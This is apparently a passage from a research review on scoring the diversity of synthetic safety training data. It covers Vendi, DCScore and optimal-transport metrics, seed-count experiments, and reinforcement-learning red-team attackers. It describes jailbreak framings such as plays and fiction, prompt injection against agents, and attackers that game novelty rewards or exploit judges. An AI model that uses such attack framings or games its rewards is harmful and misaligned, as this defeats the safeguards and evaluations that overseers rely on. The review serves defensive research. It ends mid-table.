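The two forged-note requests with different wording should now be near neighbours, which is an improvement on n-grams. But the mean distance changes little when a dataset with many kinds of prompt loses some of them. Suppose a large dataset has $k$ equally common kinds, and prompts have similarity 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. The mean distance is then about $1 - 1/k$, so going from 100 kinds of attack to 50 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

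Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, some simulated and some made of Wikipedia text. They changed one component of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) in five steps while holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each score moved in the right direction. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three components. Graph entropy, the entropy of a network built by linking the embeddings, did best overall.

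The choice of embedding model also determines which aspect of the text the score measures, according to *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a software tool with 22 such measures. Rankings are fairly stable across embedding models, at least among general-purpose ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.91 between the results of two embedding models, but warns that the raw values are not comparable. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), three embedding models agreed closely on the diversity of creative writing. However, one of the three reads only the first 384 tokens (word pieces) of a text. A model with this limit would miss a harmful request at the end of a long role-play.

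Agreement between embedding models doesn't show that they capture attack tactics. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing the approach, both n-grams and embeddings placed two solutions with the same approach further apart than the usual distance between solutions with different approaches. Both measures also did worse on problems where all solutions shared a lot of set-up text, which hid the differences. By analogy, a score could rate 50 paraphrases of one attack as more varied than five different attacks that share a long introduction.

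Using such a score as a training target makes the problem worse. Lee, Kim and colleagues counted the different approaches in samples of 16 correct solutions from a small model. The average was 2.30 before reinforcement learning, 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 1.52 after a method that also rewarded varied wording.

### The effective number of prompts

Ecologists have long had a way to avoid the insensitivity of averages. They report the number of equally common species that would give a forest the same diversity. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted this idea to any set of items for which a similarity can be computed. Put the similarities between $n$ prompts in a matrix $K$, with 1 for each prompt's similarity to itself. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares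 of separate groups. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where $0 \log 0$ counts as 0. Take four prompts, two identical requests for a forged note and two identical requests to change a mark, and set the similarity between the two kinds to 0. Then

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

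has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is

$$\exp\left(\tfrac12 \log 2 + \tfrac12 \log 2\right) = 2$$

If the four prompts are completely different, $K/4$ has ¼ everywhere on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. All four eigenvalues are ¼, so the score is $\exp(\log 4) = 4$. Going from 100 kinds of attack to 50 would halve the score.

Rare kinds still count for little. If 10% of the prompts use a play and the rest are plain, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between them, the score is 1.38. If only 0.4% use a play, it is 1.03, hardly different from the score of 1 for a dataset with no plays at all. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a remedy in the form of a whole family of scores, each with an order $q$:

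$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare items, and the paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. With $q = 0.1$, the dataset with 0.4% plays scores 1.66.

The number of prompts also affects the Vendi score. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that researchers often use fewer than 10,000 items because the score takes a lot of computation. In the paper's experiments, the score had not stabilized at such sizes with some similarity functions, including the popular Gaussian one.

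*DCScore*, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, replaces the eigenvalues with a classification task. It treats every prompt as its own class and asks how confidently each prompt could be matched to itself rather than to the others:

$$\text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(K_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}$$

A prompt with many near-duplicates gets a small share of its own row. The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the score separates similar prompts. With $\tau = 0.1$, the two pairs of duplicates score 2.00 and the four distinct prompts score 4.00, as with Vendi. With $\tau = 1$, they score 1.46 and 1.90, so the result is no longer a count of distinct items. However, Zhu and colleagues found that low values of $\tau$ weakened the score's agreement with the temperature at which a model had generated the text, an independent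 indicator of diversity. DCScore's advantage is its speed, since it took about a quarter as long as Vendi on 64,000 texts with a Gaussian similarity function.

Zhu and colleagues validated DCScore mainly by its correlation with generation temperature, which rounded to 0.98 or higher in all eight settings. But the share of unique n-grams correlated almost as strongly, at 0.97 or higher. Raising the temperature varies both wording and content, so this test can't show whether a score captures anything beyond wording. A comparison with human rankings gave lower correlations, between 0.79 and 0.90.

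### Sorting prompts into kinds

A language model can also sort prompts by criteria that embeddings may miss. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, built such a method for very large text collections. The model first looks at small random samples and proposes features on which the texts differ. It then groups ten random texts at a time by those features, gives a reason for each group, and checks the groups in a further step. After $N$ batches, the score is

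$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{C_i}{S_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of groups in batch $i$ and $S_i$ the number of texts per group. Ten texts in five groups of two give 2.5, and ten texts in ten groups give 10.

The small batches limit what the score can detect. With 100 equally common kinds of attack, ten random prompts contain 9.6 different kinds on average, and with 50 kinds they contain 9.1. Losing half the kinds would therefore change the score only slightly, even if the model sorted the prompts perfectly.

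Models sort texts fairly well when the criterion is clear. The judge used by Lee, Kim and colleagues agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs of mathematical solutions, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. But when they rewarded a model for solutions that the judge considered different, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of finding new approaches. Judges can also confuse diversity with quality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that judges often rated poor text as less diverse, which could be a problem for attack prompts, since real ones are often misspelt or garbled.

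Instead of letting a model invent the groups, a developer can write a *taxonomy*, a fixed list $T$ of categories, and calculate coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(D) = \frac{\text{number of categories in } T \text{ with at least one prompt in } D}{\text{number of categories in } T}$$

This is the simplest score and the only one so far that shows which categories are missing. It needs correct labels, and it measures variety but not balance, since a category counts as covered whether it has one prompt or a thousand. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the categories, an objection that Friedman and Dieng raise against similar counts in another field. Suppose a taxonomy has ten topics and ten attack tactics. Ten prompts, each with a different topic and a different tactic, cover both lists completely but only 10% of the 100 combinations. The training data may then contain no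 request for a forged letter framed as a play, even though it includes other requests for forged letters and other requests framed as plays.

### Comparing a dataset with a reference

Besides a taxonomy, the reference can be a collection of texts that represents what the data should cover. Researchers on image generation have used reference collections for years, usually with one score for *fidelity*, which measures whether the generated items look like the reference, and one for *diversity*, which measures whether they cover all of it. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) builds such a pair of scores for training data using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another.

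The method represents each dataset as a set of weighted points in the embedding space. The generated data $G$ has points $\theta_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$, and the reference $H$ has points $\eta_j$ with weights $\beta_j$. The points can be cluster centres or individual texts. The calculation needs three quantities.

1. The nearest-point cost $N$ is the average distance from the generated data to the closest reference point: $N = \sum_i \alpha_i \min_j d(\theta_i, \eta_j)$. Several generated points may share one reference point, and some reference points may receive nothing.
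2. The transport cost $W_1$ is the lowest average distance over which the weight of $G$ can be moved so that it matches $H$ exactly. Every reference point must now receive its full weight.
3. The scale $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference.

The scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W_1 - N)/\kappa}$$

Suppose half of the reference data lies at 0 (forged notes) and half at 10 (changed marks), and all the generated data lies at 0. Every generated prompt sits on a reference point, so $N = 0$ and fidelity is 1. To match the reference, half of the generated data's weight must move a distance of 10, so $W_1 = 5$. Two random draws from the reference are 10 apart half the time and otherwise coincide, so $\kappa = 5$. Diversity is therefore $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

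The diversity score can mislead on its own. If all the generated data lies at 5, $N$ and $W_1$ are both 5 and diversity is a perfect 1, even though the dataset is one prompt repeated. The problem shows up in the fidelity, which is only 0.37.

Wang, Manole and colleagues tested the scores on ten collections of scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, each with ten subject categories. Adding categories to a dataset raised its diversity score in all ten collections, while fidelity mostly showed no clear trend. In a second test on generated mathematics problems, the diversity score also rose with the number of seed problems. For that test, they generated a reference from the full set of original human-written problems instead of using the originals themselves, because differences in style between human and generated text would have mixed with the differences in content they wanted to measure.

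For safety data, real attacks differ from generated ones in style, so a comparison against a reference set of real attacks would reflect differences in style as well as coverage. A generated reference set avoids that problem but will lack any attacks its generator doesn't write.

### Missing kinds of attack

A diversity score calculated only from the prompts in a dataset, without a reference, cannot show that a whole class of attack is missing. This limitation applies to the Vendi score, self-BLEU, compression, mean pairwise distance, DCScore and clustering. For example, four completely different prompts have a Vendi score of 4 whether pupils know four ways to cheat or forty. A high score means that the prompts differ from one another, but they could all still be forged letters.

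A reference built from known attacks can reveal a missing class only if someone has already recorded that class. If the school's staff know about notes and marks but nobody has thought of stolen exam papers, a dataset split equally between notes and marks has perfect fidelity and diversity. Adding a real threat that the reference lacks can even lower both scores. If stolen papers are at 30 on the same scale and the generated data is split equally between notes, marks and stolen papers, fidelity drops from 1 to 0.26 and diversity from 1 to 0.72, although the dataset still covers everything in the reference. A developer choosing between the two datasets by these scores would discard the better one.

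An overall diversity score can stay high even when a known class is missing. If the reference has 100 equally common and equally distant classes and the generated data covers 99 of them evenly, the score is 0.99. Counting the prompts in each known class would reveal the missing one.

### How reliable are the reference-based scores?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of such scores with 14 simple checks on artificial data where the right answer was known. Every score failed many of the checks. The researchers conclude that a developer can't use any of the scores to judge whether a dataset is good in absolute terms, though some may help to compare two datasets.

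Three of the checks resemble a dataset that is missing attack classes. In two, the reference had ten clusters and the generated data gradually lost nine, either one after another or all at the same time. In the third, the generated data first gained the reference's clusters and then added new ones. Of the six diversity scores, only *probabilistic recall* behaved broadly as it should in all three checks. It still failed the stricter requirement of coming close to 0 or 1 in the extreme cases, so its value would not show how much was missing.

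All six diversity scores failed when one broad cluster replaced two separate ones, which is similar to the case above where all the data lies at 5. They also failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. The same problem might occur with two prompts that have the same topic, language and length but different attack tactics, depending on how the embedding model represents tactics. Dataset size affected every score, in many cases even at around 10,000 items.

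Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that real data looks nothing like these artificial clusters by arguing that a score that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is a good reason for caution, but they did not test text, so their results don't show how large the errors would be there. Despite the word "all" in their title, they tested only six pairs of reference-based scores, which did not include the Vendi score or DCScore. The optimal-transport scores came a year later, and Wang, Manole and colleagues acknowledge the criticism without offering a solution.

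## How much does the number of seeds matter?

The controlled experiments on this question use school mathematics, emails, newsgroup posts, code and general text, not harmful requests. They mainly test the first link, from seeds to generated data. Most also train a model on the data and evaluate it, which gives some evidence about the second link, but for skills such as arithmetic, not refusal.

Developers of general-purpose data often have many seeds. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) mention one recipe for coding data that starts from 80,000 code snippets and another recipe that starts from more than 500,000 text passages. Safety developers may have far fewer, so small seed sets matter most here.

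### Rewriting each seed

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,800 human-written word problems for schoolchildren, with about 7,400 for training and the rest for testing. Wang, Manole and colleagues, who devised the optimal-transport scores, used it to vary the number of seeds while keeping the dataset size almost constant. They took between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seeds and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite each one repeatedly. The number of seeds ranged from seven, with 999 rewrites each, to about 740, with nine rewrites each. Including the seeds, each dataset had between 7,000 and 7,500 problems.

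The rewrites stayed close to their seeds. In one example from the prompt, the seed has Natalia selling clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the rewrite has Ryan selling 8 packs of gum in September and twice as many in October. The researchers asked for creative names and contexts and set a high temperature of 1.5, but the task was still to write a similar problem. GPT-5.2 then wrote a step-by-step solution to each rewrite.

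The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on each of the seven datasets and tested it on GSM8K's test problems. Accuracy clearly tended to rise with the number of seeds. Across the seven datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with the diversity score. Its correlation with fidelity was −0.67, which could be chance with so few datasets.

The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only seven points, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.996. The number of seeds drove both diversity and accuracy, so any score that rises steadily with the number of seeds would correlate well with accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the number of seeds matters than that this score captures why.

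The datasets with more seeds also contained more human-written problems, about 740 instead of seven, and those might explain the improvement. Wang, Manole and colleagues tested this with an eighth dataset, which had one rewrite of every training problem and none of the originals. A model trained on it did better on the test than a model trained on the original problems, and the same happened with a 3-billion-parameter model. So generated data can match human data when the seeds are varied enough. Its advantage over the originals may come from the solutions, though, since GPT-5.2 wrote new ones, which may have been clearer than the human ones.

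The larger model was also more accurate with more seeds, but it did well even with few seeds. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly brought out arithmetic the model could already do.

Clustering and held-out tests can both fail to reveal narrow data. In this experiment, the embeddings of the generated problems formed no clear clusters, and standard clustering methods failed on them, so a developer who counted clusters could have missed the difference between seven seeds and 740. The researchers also set aside 200 problems from each dataset to decide which version of the trained model to keep. With seven seeds, practically all of those 200 are rewrites of the same seven problems that the model trained on, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model does on other problems. A developer would face the same limitation after generating harmful requests from a few seeds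 and holding back a tenth of them to test refusals. For example, if every seed asks for a forged note, the test measures only whether the model refuses to forge notes.

### Showing seeds as examples

The number of seeds seems to matter less when a looser prompt gives the generator more freedom. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues also used GSM8K, but each of their prompts showed three seeds and asked only for a new school mathematics problem. Meta's post-trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 1,000 problems from a seed set of between 3 and 3,000, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the result.

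Before this training, the small model solved 21.8% of 500 test problems. Training on data from three seeds lowered that to 17.8%. Larger seed sets raised it to between 28.4% and 35.6%, and the gains had levelled off by around 100 seeds. With only 500 problems, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the differences among the larger seed sets mean little.

The number of possible seed combinations may explain much of this curve. With three seeds, all 1,000 prompts contain the same three examples, and only random sampling makes the outputs differ. Ten seeds can form 120 different groups of three, and 100 seeds can form 161,700, enough to make nearly every prompt unique. After that, another seed helps only if it adds a kind of problem that neither the other seeds nor the generator would have supplied.

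The datasets of Wang, Manole and colleagues were about seven times as large, which may be one reason more seeds kept helping there. But the prompts also differed. A rewrite has to stay close to its seed, so the seeds almost entirely determine the range of the data. A generator given only examples can also draw on what it learned in training. Safety datasets can combine the two. When an attack model disguises a seed request as role-play, as in the process for Kimi K2, it can invent new disguises, but the topic still comes from the seed.

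### Generators without post-training

If post-training narrows a model's output, a *base model*, which has had no post-training, should need fewer seeds. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tested this by giving the same three examples to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They measured the mean cosine similarity between pairs of outputs, where lower means more varied. The base model scored 0.350 against the instruction-tuned model's 0.450 for emails, 0.162 against 0.256 for newsgroup posts, and 0.313 against 0.421 for mathematics problems. Its temperature was also lower (0.7 instead of 1.0), which normally makes output less varied.

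The ranking reversed on a coding task in which the models wrote questions about what a described program would output. The base model's similarity was 0.468 against 0.389, and Zhu, Asawa and colleagues found that it was repeating phrases from the examples. A base model avoids one cause of narrow data but may be more prone to another, which is copying. A small seed set makes copying worse because the same few phrases appear in every prompt.

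Base models also write worse problems. In one, 45 pupils need buses that hold 23 each, and the solution is to rent one bus and put the other 22 pupils in a school van that wasn't in the question. The researchers' method, Base-Refine (BARE), therefore has the base model write the drafts and an instruction-tuned model correct them one by one without changing their theme. Mean similarity was 0.313 before the corrections and 0.305 after, so they did not reduce variety.

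The table shows the small model's accuracy on GSM8K after training on 1,000 problems, all from three seeds. The columns give the version of Llama-3.1-70B that wrote the drafts.

| Who corrected the drafts | Instruction-tuned drafts | Base drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 25.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 35.8% |

Using base drafts adds 4 to 5 points in every row, and correction by GPT-4o adds 13 points in both columns. So the variety of the drafts helped, but their quality mattered more. The difference in the first row is the least certain, because an appendix to the paper also gives 22.4% for the uncorrected instruction-tuned drafts, which would remove it. For comparison, training on 1,000 of the original human-written problems gave 26.6%.

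The advantage of base drafts disappeared at around 100 seeds, when the instruction-tuned generator caught up with BARE. BARE's accuracy stayed between 29.8% and 36.8% for every size of seed set. In this experiment, the diversity of the base model's drafts therefore substituted for about 100 human examples.

*FLAMES*, a comparison of ten ways to generate mathematics data, found that with a fixed generation budget, covering more problems mattered more than keeping only those with reliable solutions. This is compatible with BARE's finding about quality, because discarding faulty problems reduces coverage, and BARE instead repairs them and keeps their themes. In safety data, the equivalent of a repair is to try again for an acceptable refusal, as López-Ávila and colleagues did with their political prompts, instead of dropping the request.

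### Less clear results on other tasks

Lower similarity did not always produce a better model. On the coding task, the 8-billion-parameter base model's output was again more repetitive than the instruction-tuned version's (similarity of 0.468 against 0.416), but training on it gave higher accuracy (24.9% against 20.6%). BARE with the same pair of models reached 28.1%. With the 70-billion-parameter pair, training on the instruction-tuned model's data gave slightly better results than training on data from the base model or BARE.

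The email task is the closest of these to a guard model's task, because the classifier has to separate spam from legitimate messages. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues trained the classifier on 500 generated emails and tested it on 500 real ones. The table gives its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

| Generators | Instruction-tuned | Base | BARE |
|---|---|---|---|
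| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.872 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.771 |

In both rows the instruction-tuned model wrote the most repetitive emails, but with the larger generators its emails produced the best classifier. Two rows are too few to explain why, but they show that a developer can't rank training sets for a classifier by mean similarity alone.

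### Asking for variety in the prompt

Prompting for variety is easier than finding more seeds or a base model. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tried several prompting methods with GPT-4o. The last column of the table below gives the small model's accuracy after training on the mathematics problems.

| Method | Similarity, emails | Similarity, mathematics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identical requests | 0.574 | 0.427 | 22% |
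| A persona for the model to adopt | 0.580 | 0.308 | 24% |
| Earlier outputs shown, with a request to differ | 0.511 | 0.398 | 17% |
| Several items in one reply | 0.363 | 0.347 | 25% |

By this measure, personas made the mathematics problems as varied as the base model's. According to the researchers, most of the added variety was in the story around each problem and not in the mathematics. The accuracy results fit that explanation, since training on the persona data gave 24%, compared with 33% for BARE when a small base model wrote the drafts and GPT-4o corrected them. Personas could have the same effect on the school's data. A keen goalkeeper and a pupil who loves horses might give different details when asking for a forged note, but they would still be asking for the same forgery.

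The researchers also gave GPT-4o randomly chosen examples from a larger seed set in each prompt. Compared with separate identical requests, this made the emails somewhat more varied (mean similarity fell from 0.574 to 0.511) but the mathematics problems slightly more alike (from 0.427 to 0.463). Adding seeds therefore does not guarantee more variety, at least as measured by mean similarity.

Raising the temperature also did little. For an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned generator on the coding task, going from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced similarity from 0.450 to 0.365. Accuracy after training fell from 22.9% to 20.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

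### Topics as seeds

Some safety datasets start from a list of topics instead of example requests. Chen and colleagues tested topic seeds on a much larger scale, with general text. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write textbook-style passages about 100,000 or 300,000 of them, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic. They trained small language models from scratch on each set mixed with 34 billion tokens of real text.

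The researchers measured diversity by having a model sort ten texts at a time. Data generated from more topics generally scored higher. Using more passages per topic raised the score at first, but then it levelled off or fell. The models' average accuracy on tests of reasoning and common sense followed the same pattern.

The sets ranged from 0.58 to 4.43 billion tokens, and the researchers weighted each one to count as 4.5 billion. The models therefore trained on each passage in the smallest set about eight times as often as each passage in the largest, which could account for part of the advantage of more topics. This repetition can't explain why extra passages per topic stopped helping, because the sets with more passages per topic were repeated less. More likely, GPT-4o ran short of new things to write about the same topic. This limit could matter more for safety data than it did in this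 experiment, because a developer who asks for 1,000 harmful requests in each of 20 categories goes far beyond 30 per topic, unless something else in the prompt varies.

Chen and colleagues also kept the topics fixed and changed the prompt template. Asking for different styles, such as a blog post or an academic textbook, increased diversity. Adding a target reader for each passage increased it further and produced the best models. Personas did better here than in *BARE*, perhaps because the reader of an explanation affects what it has to cover, whereas a persona doesn't change the arithmetic in a word problem. In a harmful request, a persona might change only the small talk, or it might change what the person wants and how they would try to get it.

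GPT-4o produced less diverse data when it was given several topics and chose which to combine than when it was assigned one topic per passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the free combinations introduced redundancy. If so, having a program assign each combination of topic and attack tactic may produce more diverse data than letting the model choose.

The choice of generator also affected diversity. GPT-4o wrote more diverse text than the older GPT-3.5 from the same kind of prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote more diverse text than Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model of similar size. A mixture of all four generators' output was slightly more diverse than the output of any one of them.

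Larger models gained more from diverse data in Chen and colleagues' experiments, whereas Wang, Manole and colleagues' larger model handled few seeds better. The training stage could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' models had to learn nearly everything from the data, while a model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. Refusal training happens during fine-tuning, so Wang, Manole and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to it.

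### From mathematics to harmful requests

GSM8K's test problems come from the same collection as its training problems, so a model trained on data that covers the common kinds of problem will score well. When accuracy levels off at 100 seeds, the kinds of problem still missing from the data may be too rare to show up in the test. A kind that makes up 0.1% of all problems has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 test questions. But an attacker who finds an equally rare kind of request that the model fails to refuse can send only requests of that kind.

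Even an attacker who guesses at random does much better than an average score suggests. Suppose a model fails to refuse 2% of all kinds of harmful request. A test that samples the kinds evenly gives it 98%, which looks excellent. But someone who tries 50 kinds at random has a

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

chance of getting through at least once.

Performance on data unlike the training set is closer to the safety problem. *Prismatic Synthesis* introduces a diversity measure based on how each example would change the model's parameters in training, rather than on its wording or embedding. This measure had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar test sets, both in mathematics and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. *FLAMES* also found that training on data generated from easier problems improved results on competition-level mathematics. So the benefits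 of varied data can extend beyond the distribution the seeds came from. Still, those test sets were fixed in advance, and nobody had searched them for questions on which a particular model fails.

Harmful requests also vary in more ways than GSM8K problems, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Ten topics and ten attack tactics make 100 combinations. If each seed is equally likely to fall on any of them, 100 seeds cover about 63%. Adding ten contexts, such as different languages or stages of a conversation, makes 1,000 combinations, of which 100 seeds cover about 10% and 740 seeds about 52%. People who write seeds favour the obvious cases, so real coverage would be lower. The generator can fill some of the gaps, but 100 seeds may still be far too few for attacks, even if they are enough for school mathematics.

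There is also a reason to expect refusal to need fewer seeds than problem-solving. A model has to work out a new answer to each new kind of problem, but it can give the same refusal to a new kind of harmful request. If it already recognises the request as harmful, a few hundred examples might be enough to teach it to refuse. If an attack hides the harm, more examples of undisguised requests may not help much.

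The comparison between base and instruction-tuned generators could also give different results for harmful requests. An instruction-tuned model may decline to write some of them, possibly the most serious ones, which might leave gaps in its output that no mathematics experiment would reveal. A base model is less likely to decline, but BARE passes every draft to an instruction-tuned model for correction, and that model might refuse or tone the request down.

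## Do automated attackers settle on a few kinds of attack?

An instruction-tuned model may decline to write harmful requests, but reinforcement learning can teach it to write them. The developer pairs an *attacker* model with a *defender*, the model being tested for weaknesses, and rewards the attacker when the defender gives an unsafe answer. Attackers trained this way succeed much more often than models that only follow a prompt. They also tend to repeat themselves, as Perez and colleagues' model did when it kept asking about being invisible. Developers often train the defender on the successful attacks, so a repetitive attacker makes the training data less varied.

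### Why rewarding only success leads to repetition

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, write the usual objective for an attacker $\pi$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\; y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the defender $p$ replies with $y$, and $r$ scores how unsafe the reply is. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote before, so a copy of a working attack gets as much reward as the original.

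A small difference in success rates is enough to cause repetition. If $s(x)$ is the average score of a prompt, the best solution has the same form as in the calculation for typicality bias:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{s(x)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the school's assistant writes the forged letter for 60% of requests framed as a play and 50% of requests framed as a translation exercise, and the attacker starts by using each framing half the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the attacker ends up using the play in 88% of its attacks. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it uses the play in more than 99.99%, although translation exercises still work half the time.

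Many recent attackers use a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and attack $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Four copies of one trick get the same weights as four different tricks, and training makes a new idea less likely if it happens to fail. If all 16 attacks succeed, every weight is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker back towards variety.

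Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed three training runs in which a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender were trained in turn. After 24 attacker updates, the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. The share of harmful goals on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical made up 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Part of the decline in distance came from the attacks getting longer. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell to between 68% and 72% of its starting value. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the decline look more certain than it is.

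The attacks might narrow because the defender learns to block one after another until only a few still work. Tava tested this in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), by freezing the defender in one run. The attacks narrowed sooner in that run. After 12 updates, the distance was 50% of its starting value with the frozen defender and 89% with one that kept learning. After 24 updates, it was 52% and 55%, so training the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The length of the delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run, and the two runs had already diverged while their settings were still the same.

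These runs fit the reward-based explanation. Attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the rest, a gap about as large as in the school example. Late in both runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with that opening. But Tava did not change the reward, so this is not a direct test. A score based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed during training, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the narrowing.

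### The trade-off between success and diversity

Since Perez and colleagues' work in 2022, researchers have reported a trade-off between variety and success. According to Wang, Xue and colleagues, attackers that only follow a prompt write varied but weak attacks, while reinforcement learning makes the attacks effective but very similar. Later methods restored some variety but made the attacks less successful. One of them, GFlowNets, trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of maximising the reward. In the school example, the play would then make up 55% of the attacks.

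Attack success and variety sometimes rise together. In Tava's run with a learning defender, at least one of eight attacks worked for 92% of goals after eight updates, and the attacks were about 10% more varied than at the start. Variety fell only later, so a developer who saves the successful attacks from every stage of training would get more variety than one who uses only the final attacker.

### Rewards for novelty

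The obvious remedy is to pay for novelty as well as success:

$$R(x) = s(x) + w\, n(x)$$

Here $n(x)$ is high when $x$ differs from earlier attacks, and $w$ sets how much that counts. A common choice for $n$ is the negative average cosine similarity between the embedding of $x$ and the embeddings of earlier attacks. In the school example, the attacker would switch to translation exercises once their novelty was worth more than the play's 10-point advantage.

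*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests a penalty of this kind. With the penalty, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of goal it had trained on but more often on other kinds, and its successful attacks were more varied. But with some settings, including those that had worked best without the penalty, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

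An attacker can also earn a novelty reward without finding a new strategy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attacker, RL-Hammer, that did this by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text. Rewarding randomness in word choice has a similar weakness. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that work on individual tokens. One made the attacks slightly more diverse but was hard to tune, and the other kept the word choice varied without changing the dominant strategy.

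The defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained alongside their attacker remained vulnerable to unfamiliar jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers fell from 18.8% to between 4.7% and 8.1%, depending on the attacker. On a set of jailbreaks unlike the training attacks, the rate fell from 39.3% to about 25%, compared with 10.3% for a rival method. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may be the reason, but they did not test this by training on more varied ones.

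He and colleagues reward automated attackers for new strategies instead of new wording. They study *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The agent should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task, which is different from refusing a request.

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes in general terms how it diverts the agent.
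2. A program condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of reusable strategies, which it rebuilds at regular intervals without dropping the old entries.
3. Another model rates how well the dictionary explains each new attack. The result is a score, ES, between 0 and 1.

The extra reward for an attack $d$ is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, d)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 otherwise. A reworded copy of an old attack has an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing. Nonsense may be novel, but it fails and also earns nothing.

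The researchers compared this attacker with two earlier ones, RL-Hammer and PISmith, by training two small models on the successful attacks from each. They then tested the trained models against three other attack methods on 40 tasks. The last two columns of the table show the success rate of the best of these three methods after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning.

| Defender | Source of training attacks | Training tasks with a success | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
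|---|---|---|---|---|
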